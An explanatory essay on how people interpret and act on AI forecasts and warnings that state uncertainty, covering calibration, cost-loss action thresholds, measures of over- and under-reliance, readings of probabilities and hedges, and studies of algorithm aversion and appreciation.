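# How people act on AI forecasts and warnings that state their uncertainty

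## What a stated probability means and when it justifies action

An *AI forecast* is an AI system's prediction of something such as rainfall, a machine failure or the course of an illness, usually stated with a probability or a range. An *AI warning* is an alert that the system sends when its estimate of a risk passes a level that somebody chose beforehand. If a hospital sets its alarm at a 10% risk of deterioration, a patient with an estimated risk of 12% triggers a warning, but a patient at 9% has only a forecast. To call a response to a forecast or warning a mistake, researchers need to know what a sensible person would have done with the number. Meteorologists worked out much of the answer decades before AI models began forecasting the weather.

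*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two farmers who might receive a forecast of a 30% chance that the first rains of the season are a false start, followed by a dry spell that ruins young crops. One farmer lives off the crop, finds 30% too risky and waits. The other has a secure income outside farming and can afford to plant. Both choose well, because the probability describes the weather, and the right action also depends on what each farmer stands to lose, which the forecaster does not know.

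### What the number claims

Suppose a damaging event happens in three weeks out of every ten. That 30% is the *base rate*, or how common the event is before anyone considers a forecast or other evidence about a particular week. Suppose also that three models each issue a weekly forecast, and that the pattern below repeats for years.

| | Weeks 1–5 (three events) | Weeks 6–10 (no events) | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
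|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% each week | 30% each week | yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 60% each week | 0% each week | yes | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Model C | 10% each week | 0% each week | no | 0.86 | 0.245 |

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities of an event and how often it happens. Model A is calibrated because the event follows 30% of its 30% forecasts. Model B is also calibrated, since the event happens in 60% of the weeks to which it gives a 60% chance. Model C is badly calibrated because the event happens in 60% of the weeks to which it gives a 10% chance.

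Model A is calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives every week the same probability. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give likely cases higher probabilities than unlikely ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen week with the event than to a randomly chosen week without it, with a tie counting as half. A model with no discrimination scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Models B and C rank the weeks identically, so they have the same AUC even though Model C's probabilities are far too low.

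The *Brier score* depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Model C has a worse score than even Model A.

Miscalibration of this sort is common. Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions (an ensemble) and take the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an event that occurs only 40% of the time when half the runs predict it. Such biases tend to persist, so the forecaster can use past results to correct the forecast to 40%. AI weather models need the same correction. Aitken and colleagues found that the raw monsoon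 probabilities from NGCM, a Google model that combines physics with neural networks, were overconfident.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs *C* and, if the event comes, averts a loss *L*. A person who protects pays *C* whatever happens. A person who does not protect pays nothing if the event stays away and *L* if it comes, which at probability *p* averages *pL*. Protecting is cheaper on average when *pL* exceeds *C*, that is, when

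*p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the *action threshold*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on the AI weather model of the same name, traces this cost-loss model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

If protection costs 100 (*C*) and prevents a loss of 500 (*L*), the threshold for buying it is a 20% probability. A 30% forecast puts the expected loss at 150, so paying 100 to avoid it makes sense. If protection costs 250, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same forecast no longer justifies buying it. Across 100 such forecasts, the event happens about 30 times, so never protecting loses about 15,000. Always protecting costs 10,000 at the lower price and 25,000 at the higher one.

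Protection often prevents only part of the damage. Zhu and colleagues split the loss into a part that protection can prevent, *Lp*, and a part that it cannot, *Lu*. Someone who protects now expects to pay *C* + *pLu*, and someone who does not expects to pay *p*(*Lp* + *Lu*). Both amounts include *pLu*, so the threshold for protecting is *C*/*Lp*. If the protection that costs 100 saves only 250 of the 500, the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. At a 30% forecast, the first person should now not protect, because protecting would cost 175 on average and doing nothing would cost 150. Using the whole loss to calculate the threshold would set it too low and lead people to take precautions that cost more than they save on average.

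Neither quantity has to be money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, count human suffering in the loss when a governor decides whether to evacuate a coast, though applying the rule then requires putting a number on that suffering. Flood managers in Britain may skip that step by using the basic method in the technical report *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM* (flood incident management), which is to pick a threshold such as 20, 40 or 60% from judgement and local knowledge. The report also offers more elaborate methods that weigh the cost of acting against the flood damage it would avoid.

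People can report the probability at which they would act, even though most have never calculated it. In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues asked 74 participants at a public science event at what probability of fine weather they would plan a trip to the beach, and at what probability of dangerous wind they would leave a campsite. Most would go to the beach once the chance of good weather exceeded about 70%. They would leave the campsite at lower probabilities of dangerous wind, low enough that the researchers advise a forecast presenter to raise the alarm at 30%. The reasons people gave look like costs and losses, such as a wet day at the beach with three children or the guilt of exposing a family to flying branches. One participant with a high wind threshold did not really go camping and thought that holding the tent down might be an adventure.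 Rodwell and colleagues suspect that this participant lacked experience of the danger. Most people lack experience of rare events, so their stated thresholds may rest on poor estimates of *L*. The decisions in the study were also hypothetical.

The rule minimises average loss, but a person may reasonably want something else. Suppose a household has savings of 600 and can pay 100 to protect itself against the loss of 500. If the value it gets from money grows with the square root of the amount, so that each further unit matters less, its threshold for acting falls from 20% to about 15%, because being left with only 100 would be so bad for it. Economists call this risk aversion. Aitken and colleagues prove that a forecast can make a risk-averse farmer better off while lowering expected income, for instance by prompting the farmer to buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year.

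Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, reaches a similar conclusion for warnings. In his example, a user receives daily freeze forecasts for a month, a freeze occurs one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The user's average loss is lowest when the system warns on 8% of the days without a freeze, but minimising the loss in an exceptionally bad month requires warning on 23% of them. On the performance curve he assumes, the extra false alarms raise the share of freezes caught from just under half to about three quarters.

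### What a forecast is worth to someone who uses it

The rule can also be used to calculate how much bad calibration costs the person with the 20% threshold. Without a forecast, her best policy is to protect every week, because the base rate of 30% exceeds her threshold. This costs her 1,000 over ten weeks. With perfect foresight she would protect three times and pay 300. *Relative economic value* scores a forecast on a scale where 0 matches the best policy based on the base rate alone and 1 matches perfect foresight. Model A scores 0. With Model B she protects five times and pays 500, so the model scores 0.71. Model C never goes above 10%, so she never protects and loses 1,500. It scores −0.71, which means she would have lost less by ignoring it and using the base rate.

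All this assumes that she takes the probability "at face value", which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) defines as comparing it with *C*/*L* without further information about its reliability. If she kept a record for a few seasons, she would notice that the event happens more often than not in weeks when Model C gives it a 10% chance. She could then protect in those weeks and get the same benefit as she would from Model B. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* turns this into a method of using whichever threshold would have saved the most money in past cases, whatever the quality of the probabilities. The method needs a history of forecasts and outcomes like a weather service's, which a patient facing one operation does not have.

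Current AI forecasting papers report value in these terms. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on a model that predicts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries the possible thresholds for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does the same and notes that the result is potential value, not the value a road authority would get with a threshold fixed in advance. These figures are upper limits because they assume a user who knows the best threshold and always follows it. Experiments are needed to measure how far real users fall short.

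### Why a yes-or-no message fails some of its readers

A forecaster who sends "event expected" or "no event expected" has applied one threshold for everyone. Suppose the sender's cutoff is 50% and the true chance is 30%. The message "no event expected" suits the person whose threshold is 50%, but the person with the 20% threshold goes unprotected and faces an expected loss of 150, when protection would have cost her 100. If the sender lowers the cutoff to 20%, she gets the right message, but the other person pays 250 to avoid an expected loss of 150. Wherever the sender sets the cutoff, one of them gets the wrong message when the probability is between 20% and 50%. AI warnings have the same problem, because someone has to choose the level that triggers them.

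Given the probability, each user applies their own threshold. Aitken and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to prove the general case, that every user does at least as well in expectation with calibrated probabilities as with a yes-or-no message built from them. Anyone who has the probability can reconstruct the message by applying the sender's cutoff, so they can always do what the message would have led them to do, and sometimes they can do better.

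How much a user gains from an ensemble over a single forecast depends on the user's cost-loss ratio and on how far ahead the forecast looks. Using data from spring 1999, Zhu and colleagues compared a 14-run ensemble with single forecasts, including one from a higher-resolution version of the same model. A day ahead, the ensemble was no more valuable to users with cost-loss ratios between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, but it was more valuable to most others. At five days and beyond, it was more valuable to every user. Palmer and Richardson found that a single high-resolution forecast of summer rain over Europe in 2014 had no value to users with very low or very high ratios. Statistical adjustment can turn a single forecast into a probability and recover some of the lost value, though according to Palmer and Richardson the ensemble is still better several days ahead.

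The proof assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the user understands them, and either assumption can fail. Without calibration the guarantee does not hold, as in the case of Model C. Aitken and colleagues note that comprehension varies with wording and context, and they tested their messages on farmers for that reason. People who misread "30%" might do better with a plain instruction.

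### Why one bad outcome proves little

Whether a decision is good depends on what the person could know when making it. Suppose the person with the 50% threshold declines protection at 30%, and the event happens. He loses 500 and will probably feel that he chose wrongly, but his policy is sound. In a hundred such cases, he would feel this way about thirty times and still end up 10,000 better off than if he had always protected. His neighbour with the 20% threshold would protect every time and find about seventy of her hundred precautions unnecessary, but she is also following the best policy available to her.

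Even a very large trial may not show whether a forecast is useful. Aitken and colleagues imagine a trial in which thousands of farmers receive a forecast of an 80% chance of a regional flood, thousands more receive nothing, and the flood does not happen. The comparison shows only what the precautions cost. Because all the farmers experience the same weather, the trial in effect provides only one observation of whether a flood occurs. An evaluator would have to pool many seasons and regions. Aitken and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether people change their decisions when they receive the forecast. A changed decision is evidence of benefit only if the forecast is calibrated, takes account of what the farmers already know and reaches people who understand it, so the test depends heavily on those assumptions.

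### Following and overriding

In most experiments on AI advice, the AI gives an answer or recommendation and the experimenter knows the correct one, so each decision falls into one of four categories. An *override* is a decision that differs from what the AI predicted or recommended.

| | User follows the AI | User overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | correct reliance | under-reliance |
| AI wrong | over-reliance | correct self-reliance |

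*Over-reliance* is following the AI when one should not, and *under-reliance* is not following it when one should. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies that measure them. They distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it.

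When a user's answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the user followed the advice or would have given that answer anyway. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore include a design in which people answer, see the advice, and can then revise their answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. Suppose a user works through 100 yes-or-no cases this way and at first disagrees with the AI in 40. The AI is right in 25 of those and the user in the other 15. After seeing the advice, the user switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 25 and 6 of the 15, and keeps the 60 answers that already matched.

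| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI, out of all cases | 84 of 100 = 84% |
| Override rate | final answers that depart from the AI, out of all cases | 16 of 100 = 16% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| Over-reliance | switches to a wrong AI answer, out of disagreements where the AI was wrong | 6 of 15 = 40% |
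| Under-reliance | refusals of a right AI answer, out of disagreements where the AI was right | 7 of 25 = 28% |

Some studies report the rate of favourable outcomes for each of the last two rows. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right (18 of 25 cases). Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong (9 of 15).

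Studies use different denominators for measures with the same name, so their percentages may not be comparable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the denominators in the table. Raees and Papangelis list a version of over-reliance that divides by all 40 disagreements, which gives the same user a rate of 15% instead of 40%. The override rate is 16% when divided by all cases and 40% when divided by disagreements.

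*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes *weight of advice*, a measure of how far a person moves toward an AI's numerical advice. It is the change from the person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 20%, sees an AI forecast of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the forecast, a weight of 0.25. Whether 0.25 is too little depends on how good the person's own evidence was.

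The four-cell table also judges decisions by how they turned out, which is a form of the error described in the previous section. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of disagreements and the user can't tell which. The best policy is to follow it every time, but the table would then count 30% of these decisions as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction. When a person with AI help does worse than the AI alone, the obvious explanation is that the person followed it too little, yet by the usual count most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

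Guo and colleagues instead compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever recommendation, the human's or the AI's, has the better expected payoff. This applies cost-loss reasoning to the choice between two advisers. Over-reliance means following the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-reliance means following it in a smaller share. A user can also follow the AI in the right share of disagreements but in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues count separately as discrimination loss.

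Suppose a user decides case by case whether to follow an AI's advice. The user or the AI alone, whichever is better, would earn 70 points. Choosing ideally between them in each case would earn 80, and choosing ideally while following the AI as often as the user actually does would earn 78. The user in fact earns 72. Of the 10 points that combining the two could add, the user loses 2 by following the AI too often or too rarely and 6 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling the user how accurate the AI is overall might recover the 2 points, but recovering the other 6 depends on knowing when to believe it.

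## How people read stated uncertainty

To know when to believe an AI, a user has to read the confidence it states, or guess it when the AI states none. The cost-loss rule uses the stated probability, but people act on what they think the number means. They may misunderstand which event it describes, or understand it and still give it too much or too little weight.

### What the 30% is a share of

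A forecast of a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" does not specify what the 30% refers to. Meteorologists mean that rain falls at a given place on about three in ten days with this forecast. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase meant. Only in New York did a majority give the meteorologists' answer. In the four European cities, people preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

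People who read the forecast in either of those ways think rain is certain and take the percentage as its duration or extent. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, found that some people made a similar mistake with a range for the next day's high temperature. They took its ends for the day's high and the night's low, especially when a drawing accompanied the numbers. Such mistakes cost money. Someone who should pay for protection only when the chance of rain is at least 50% will pay at 30% if he thinks the forecast means it will certainly rain for 30% of the day.

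An AI described as "90% accurate" may be much less accurate on difficult cases, which are the ones people most want help with. Suppose it gets 78 of 80 routine cases right and 12 of 20 difficult ones. It is 90% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on difficult cases, so a user who applies the overall figure to a difficult case overestimates the chance that the answer is right by 30 percentage points.

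### The weight a number carries

Someone who understands a probability may still not treat 10% as twice as important as 5%. In *prospect theory*, a model of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people multiply each outcome by a *decision weight* where the cost-loss rule would use the probability itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) described the weight with the function

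*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their estimate for losses was 0.69. For a 5% chance of a loss, 0.05^0.69 is about 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.965. The two add up to 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives a weight of 0.11, so the 5% risk counts for about twice as much as it should.

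| Stated probability of a loss | 1% | 5% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

People treat the 30% forecast as almost 30%, and they distort probabilities most near 0% and 100%. In *Probability weighting*, Collins stresses how much extra weight people give to certainty. With the weights above, going from 99% to 100% adds about 0.05 to the weight, while going from 30% to 31% adds less than 0.01.

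If the person from the previous section with the 20% threshold weights probabilities this way and otherwise values money in proportion to its amount, she will act above about 13%. If protection costs so much that the correct threshold is 80%, she will act only above about 92%. She takes too many cheap precautions and too few expensive ones, even though the forecast is calibrated and she has read it correctly.

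The Behavioral Scientist's *Probability weighting* points out that a decision weight is not necessarily a belief about how likely something is. If asked, this person might well report the 5% risk as 5%. A comprehension test would therefore miss the distortion, and a designer who saw only her choices might wrongly conclude that she had misread the display. The designer could try to cancel the distortion by changing the number. To give a 90% risk a weight of 0.9, the screen would have to show about 97%. That number would be uncalibrated and would mislead anyone who compared it with a calculated threshold.

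These values may not fully carry over to AI forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles whose odds were given as fact. The function also describes a typical pattern that many individuals do not follow. Readers of an AI forecast can also doubt the number. Someone who thinks the model's risk estimates are too high may treat a stated 5% as 1%, which would counteract the extra weight people usually give small risks.

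### Words instead of numbers

Many people find words such as "likely" more natural than percentages, but they disagree about what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability terms numerically, with "very likely" meaning at least 90%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) found that readers in 24 countries took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended values when the sentence also gave the numbers.

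Language models routinely express doubt in words, often with no fixed scale behind them. The standard experiment on how users respond comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In September 2023, the researchers gave American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and analysed the answers of 404 participants. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could look things up elsewhere.

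One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third group, half the answers had an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Participants | Final answers matching the AI's | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
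| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The people without the AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement is the rate at which people reach the same answer by themselves. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with the unhedged AI. With impersonal hedges, both measures changed in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two hedged groups directly, so the results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear". However, people shown first-person hedges said they were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.36 with impersonal hedges).

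The AI expressed doubt about a random half of its answers, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from general caution, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time and the user has a search engine. Much of the gain seems to have come on unhedged answers. In the first-person group, people were right on an estimated 73.6% of the unhedged questions and 75.7% of the hedged ones, both well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing the AI express doubt about some answers made people check the others too.

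If the AI were better, the same random hedges could make people less accurate. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). If those effects stayed the same, random hedging would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, the break-even point is about 57%. The underlying estimates are exploratory and imprecise, and people might respond differently to a system they knew to be accurate. Even so, hedges have to appear mainly on wrong answers to help users of a good model.

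Later work tested hedges that do carry information. UC Irvine (2025) reports experiments led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Steyvers calls the difference between how accurate a model's answers are and how accurate people think they are the *calibration gap*. The *discrimination gap* is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when his team matched the wording of the answers to the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Framing the Machine*, a student thesis by Jacobsen at Aalborg University, also concludes that expressed uncertainty can bring users' trust closer to what a system deserves, though a thesis is weaker evidence.

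Kim's participants still accepted wrong answers too often when the AI hedged. On questions the AI got wrong, people who answered without it were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw its wrong answer with a first-person hedge were right only 52.0% of the time.

### Chance in the world and gaps in the model's knowledge

A forecast can be uncertain because the world is unpredictable or because the forecaster lacks information. Philosophers and statisticians call the first kind *aleatory* uncertainty and the second *epistemic*. A hospital's AI might give a patient a 30% risk of deterioration because three in ten such patients deteriorate and no measurement could show which ones will. It might also give 30% because the patient's record is missing a blood test that would show whether they will deteriorate.

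When staff see only a 30% risk that a patient will deteriorate, they can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from a missing test or from chance, and the best action may depend on which it is. Suppose that protecting the patient costs 100, an unprotected deterioration costs 500, and the test costs 20. If the test would show for certain whether the patient will deteriorate, testing first costs 50 on average (20 for the test plus a 30% chance of paying 100 for protection), compared with 100 for protecting immediately. If the uncertainty is due to chance, the test reveals nothing, and staff who test first would end up paying 120.

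People infer from phrasing whether uncertainty is about something knowable or about chance. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, found that speakers tend to say "I am 90% sure" about things that somebody could know and "there is a 90% chance" about things that depend on luck. They also found that when both kinds of statement were about the same event, listeners who heard "I am sure" inferred that the speaker was reasoning from knowledge of the particular case, while those who heard "there is a chance" inferred that the speaker was reasoning from how often such things happen.

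Kim and colleagues found something similar with the medical search engine when they asked participants in the two hedged groups when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often pointed to conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). If the AI is the problem, searching elsewhere makes sense, and people who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. With impersonal hedges, the increase was smaller, from 19.2% to 26.9%, and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that wording affects behaviour by suggesting a source for the uncertainty, but the experiment did not vary the actual source, so it cannot show that people would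 respond correctly to each kind.

A few participants thought the hedges had nothing to do with the answer. They suggested that the AI wanted to avoid blame, seem more human or protect its credibility, or that its makers required a caveat on anything medical. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has good reason to skip it.

### When the AI states no confidence

Much AI output comes without a probability or a hedge, and users then infer the AI's confidence from its behaviour, as they do with people. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied these inferences in seven experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first, 113 people watched a decision-maker choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident the decision-maker seemed, from 0 to 100. The decision-maker was supposedly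 another participant in some blocks and a robot in others, but the researchers generated the accuracy and response times of both from the same human data.

The participants were fairly sophisticated judges of confidence. They inferred more confidence from faster choices and from correct ones. An easier pair of images raised their ratings when the choice was correct and lowered them slightly when it was wrong. Real people's confidence follows the same pattern, because people tend to notice when they get an easy question wrong. But the participants rated the robot as more confident than the person, and this gap reappeared in most of the later experiments.

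| What participants watched | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Visual task, "robot" with human-like behaviour | 54 | 46 |
| Visual task, "robot" with fast, machine-like behaviour | 64 | 52 |
| Visual task, "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Which of two countries has more (or fewer) people | 63 | 59 |
| Which emotion a face shows | 70 | 70 |

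Within each row the AI and the person behaved alike, so the label must have produced the gap. In the first experiment, the label also changed how people used the other evidence. They gave less weight to the difficulty of the images and more weight to speed when rating the robot than when rating the person. A user who reads an AI this way makes too little allowance for hard cases, where mistakes are most likely. The inference also affected people's decisions. In another experiment, using the judge-advisor design, participants switched to the advised answer more often when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm.

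Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to machines on tasks they think machines are good at, which would explain why the gap between robots and people disappeared for emotions. To test this, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate without telling the participants, who still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 59 to 55. Beliefs about ability therefore affect inferred confidence, but a 25-point difference in accuracy changed the ratings by only about 4 points. The gap between robots and people in the visual tasks was two to three times as large. Either people already had stronger beliefs about machines than 44 trials could instil, or something else contributes to the gap.

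The first five experiments took place between December 2022 and spring 2023, when few people had much experience with AI chatbots, so the size of the gap may have changed since. In the first experiment, the gap shrank as people watched more of the robot's choices.

Speed may not always signal confidence. ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* describes a study in which people waited up to about twenty seconds for an AI's reply and often took a moderate delay as a sign of thought. Very long waits made some of them suspect a lost connection. The two findings are compatible. In a visual task that takes about a second, a quick choice suggests that the answer was obvious, while a pause before a written reply looks like effort, which people tend to assume improves quality. Neither inference is safe with a language model, whose response time also depends on answer length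 and server load.

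## When people accept or override a forecast

A user who understands a forecast still has to combine it with what she already knows. Suppose that 10% of the patients on a ward deteriorate, and that a nurse judges one patient's risk to be 30% before seeing that an AI also puts it at 30%. The risk is 30% if she and the AI relied on the same facts, but about 62% if they relied on separate facts. In the second case, she may underestimate the risk by settling on 30% because the two estimates agree.

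### Combining a forecast with one's own evidence

The calculation is simplest in *odds*, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1/9, and a risk of 30% is odds of 3/7. Evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common that evidence is among patients who deteriorate than among those who do not. To move the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, the AI's evidence must have multiplied them by 27/7, or about 3.9. The nurse's evidence did the same. If the two sets of evidence are independent, both factors apply:

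1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49.

Odds of 81/49 equal a probability of 62%. A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the AI's odds by the nurse's odds and divide by the odds of the base rate. The division is needed because both estimates already include the base rate, which would otherwise be counted twice.

Independence here means that the AI's estimate does not help predict what the nurse noticed, either among patients who later deteriorate or among those who do not. This might roughly hold if the AI used blood tests and the nurse relied on the patient's colour and breathing. If she had used only the same blood tests, her estimate would add nothing to the AI's, and the risk would stay at 30%. Many real cases fall in between. Suppose both used the result of one test that by itself raises the risk to 20%, and each also had some separate evidence. Counting the test once and the separate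 evidence in full gives a risk of about 42%.

*Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating two estimates as independent when they rest partly on the same facts. Suppose 10% of patients on a ward deteriorate, and a nurse calls a doctor when a patient's risk reaches 50%. Two independent estimates of 30% would together raise the risk to about 62%, but if both come from readings of the same blood test, the risk is still 30% and a call is unnecessary. She can also make the opposite mistake, treating separate evidence as repetition, and not call about a patient whose risk is 62%. Averaging the two estimates has this effect, since the average of 30% and 30% is 30% whatever the base rate. On a ward where half the patients deteriorate, an estimate of 30% is below the base rate, and two independent estimates of 30% together lower the risk to about 16%.

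Few users can do this calculation, because they would need to know which facts the AI used and how reliable their own judgement is. Most experiments therefore address simpler questions, such as whether people follow an algorithm more or less than they follow a person, and whether they would have done better by following it more.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people choosing between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People were less willing to choose the model after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Reluctance to use algorithms also appears outside the laboratory. In a 2003 survey of 240 firms, cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), many firms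 did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. This does not show that the algorithms caused the difference, because better-run firms may also be quicker to adopt them.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In judge-advisor experiments, participants moved their estimates further toward the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did.

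Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and his co-authors found the strongest aversion among people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and her co-authors mostly tested people who had seen no mistakes and could accept part of the advice. The same person can show both tendencies. Suppose she moves her estimate 45% of the way toward an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward a person's, when moving 70% of the way toward the algorithm's would make her most accurate. She relies on the algorithm more than on the person, but still less than she should.

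Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies in a meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, to find out when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and did not think the task required attention to them as individuals. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human. By this account, people should accept an AI's help in detecting fraud more readily than its diagnosis of their own illness. People may also misjudge how capable an AI is, and so reject a good system or follow a bad one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results.

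### Knowing one's own ability

Someone deciding whether to override an AI needs to know how good her own judgement is. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how much this knowledge matters. The researchers recruited 732 Americans online to look at 160 photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21, which was true of half of them. A randomly chosen 493 participants saw an AI's probability alongside half of the photographs, and the other 239 worked alone. The researchers told the first group that the AI was calibrated, better than the average person and worse than the best. Participants did not learn the correct ages as they went along.

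The researchers used the photographs that participants judged without AI help to measure two things about each participant. The first was *ability*, the share of faces that the participant put on the correct side of 21. The second was the gap between that share and the participant's average confidence, where an answer of either 80% or 20% counts as 80% confidence. Someone who averages 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. About four in five participants were overconfident, and the average gap in that direction was 10.6 points.

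With AI help, average accuracy rose by 6.9 points from 65.5%. The AI alone would still have beaten most of the people it helped, as 68% of them did worse than they would have done by copying it every time. The benefit also varied with both measures. Estimates from Caplin and colleagues' statistical model imply roughly these gains for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each:

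| | Poor knowledge of own accuracy | Good knowledge of own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7 points | 10 points |
| High ability | 3 points | 5 points |

People with low ability gained more because they had more room to improve. At either level of ability, people who knew how accurate they were gained nearly 3 points more than people who did not. The odds calculation suggests why. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that someone is over 21, and the AI says 30%. Half of the people pictured are over 21, so the base-rate odds are 1, and if the two estimates are independent, their odds can be multiplied. The result is a 63% chance, so she overrides the AI. But if she is overconfident, and is right only 60% of the time when she says 80%, the correct result is 39%, and she should have followed the AI.

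Caplin and colleagues found that more confident people lost more on photographs the AI got right, because they overrode it too often, while less confident people lost more on photographs it got wrong. They built on an earlier study of radiologists, who gained nothing from an accurate AI because they combined its predictions with other information incorrectly.

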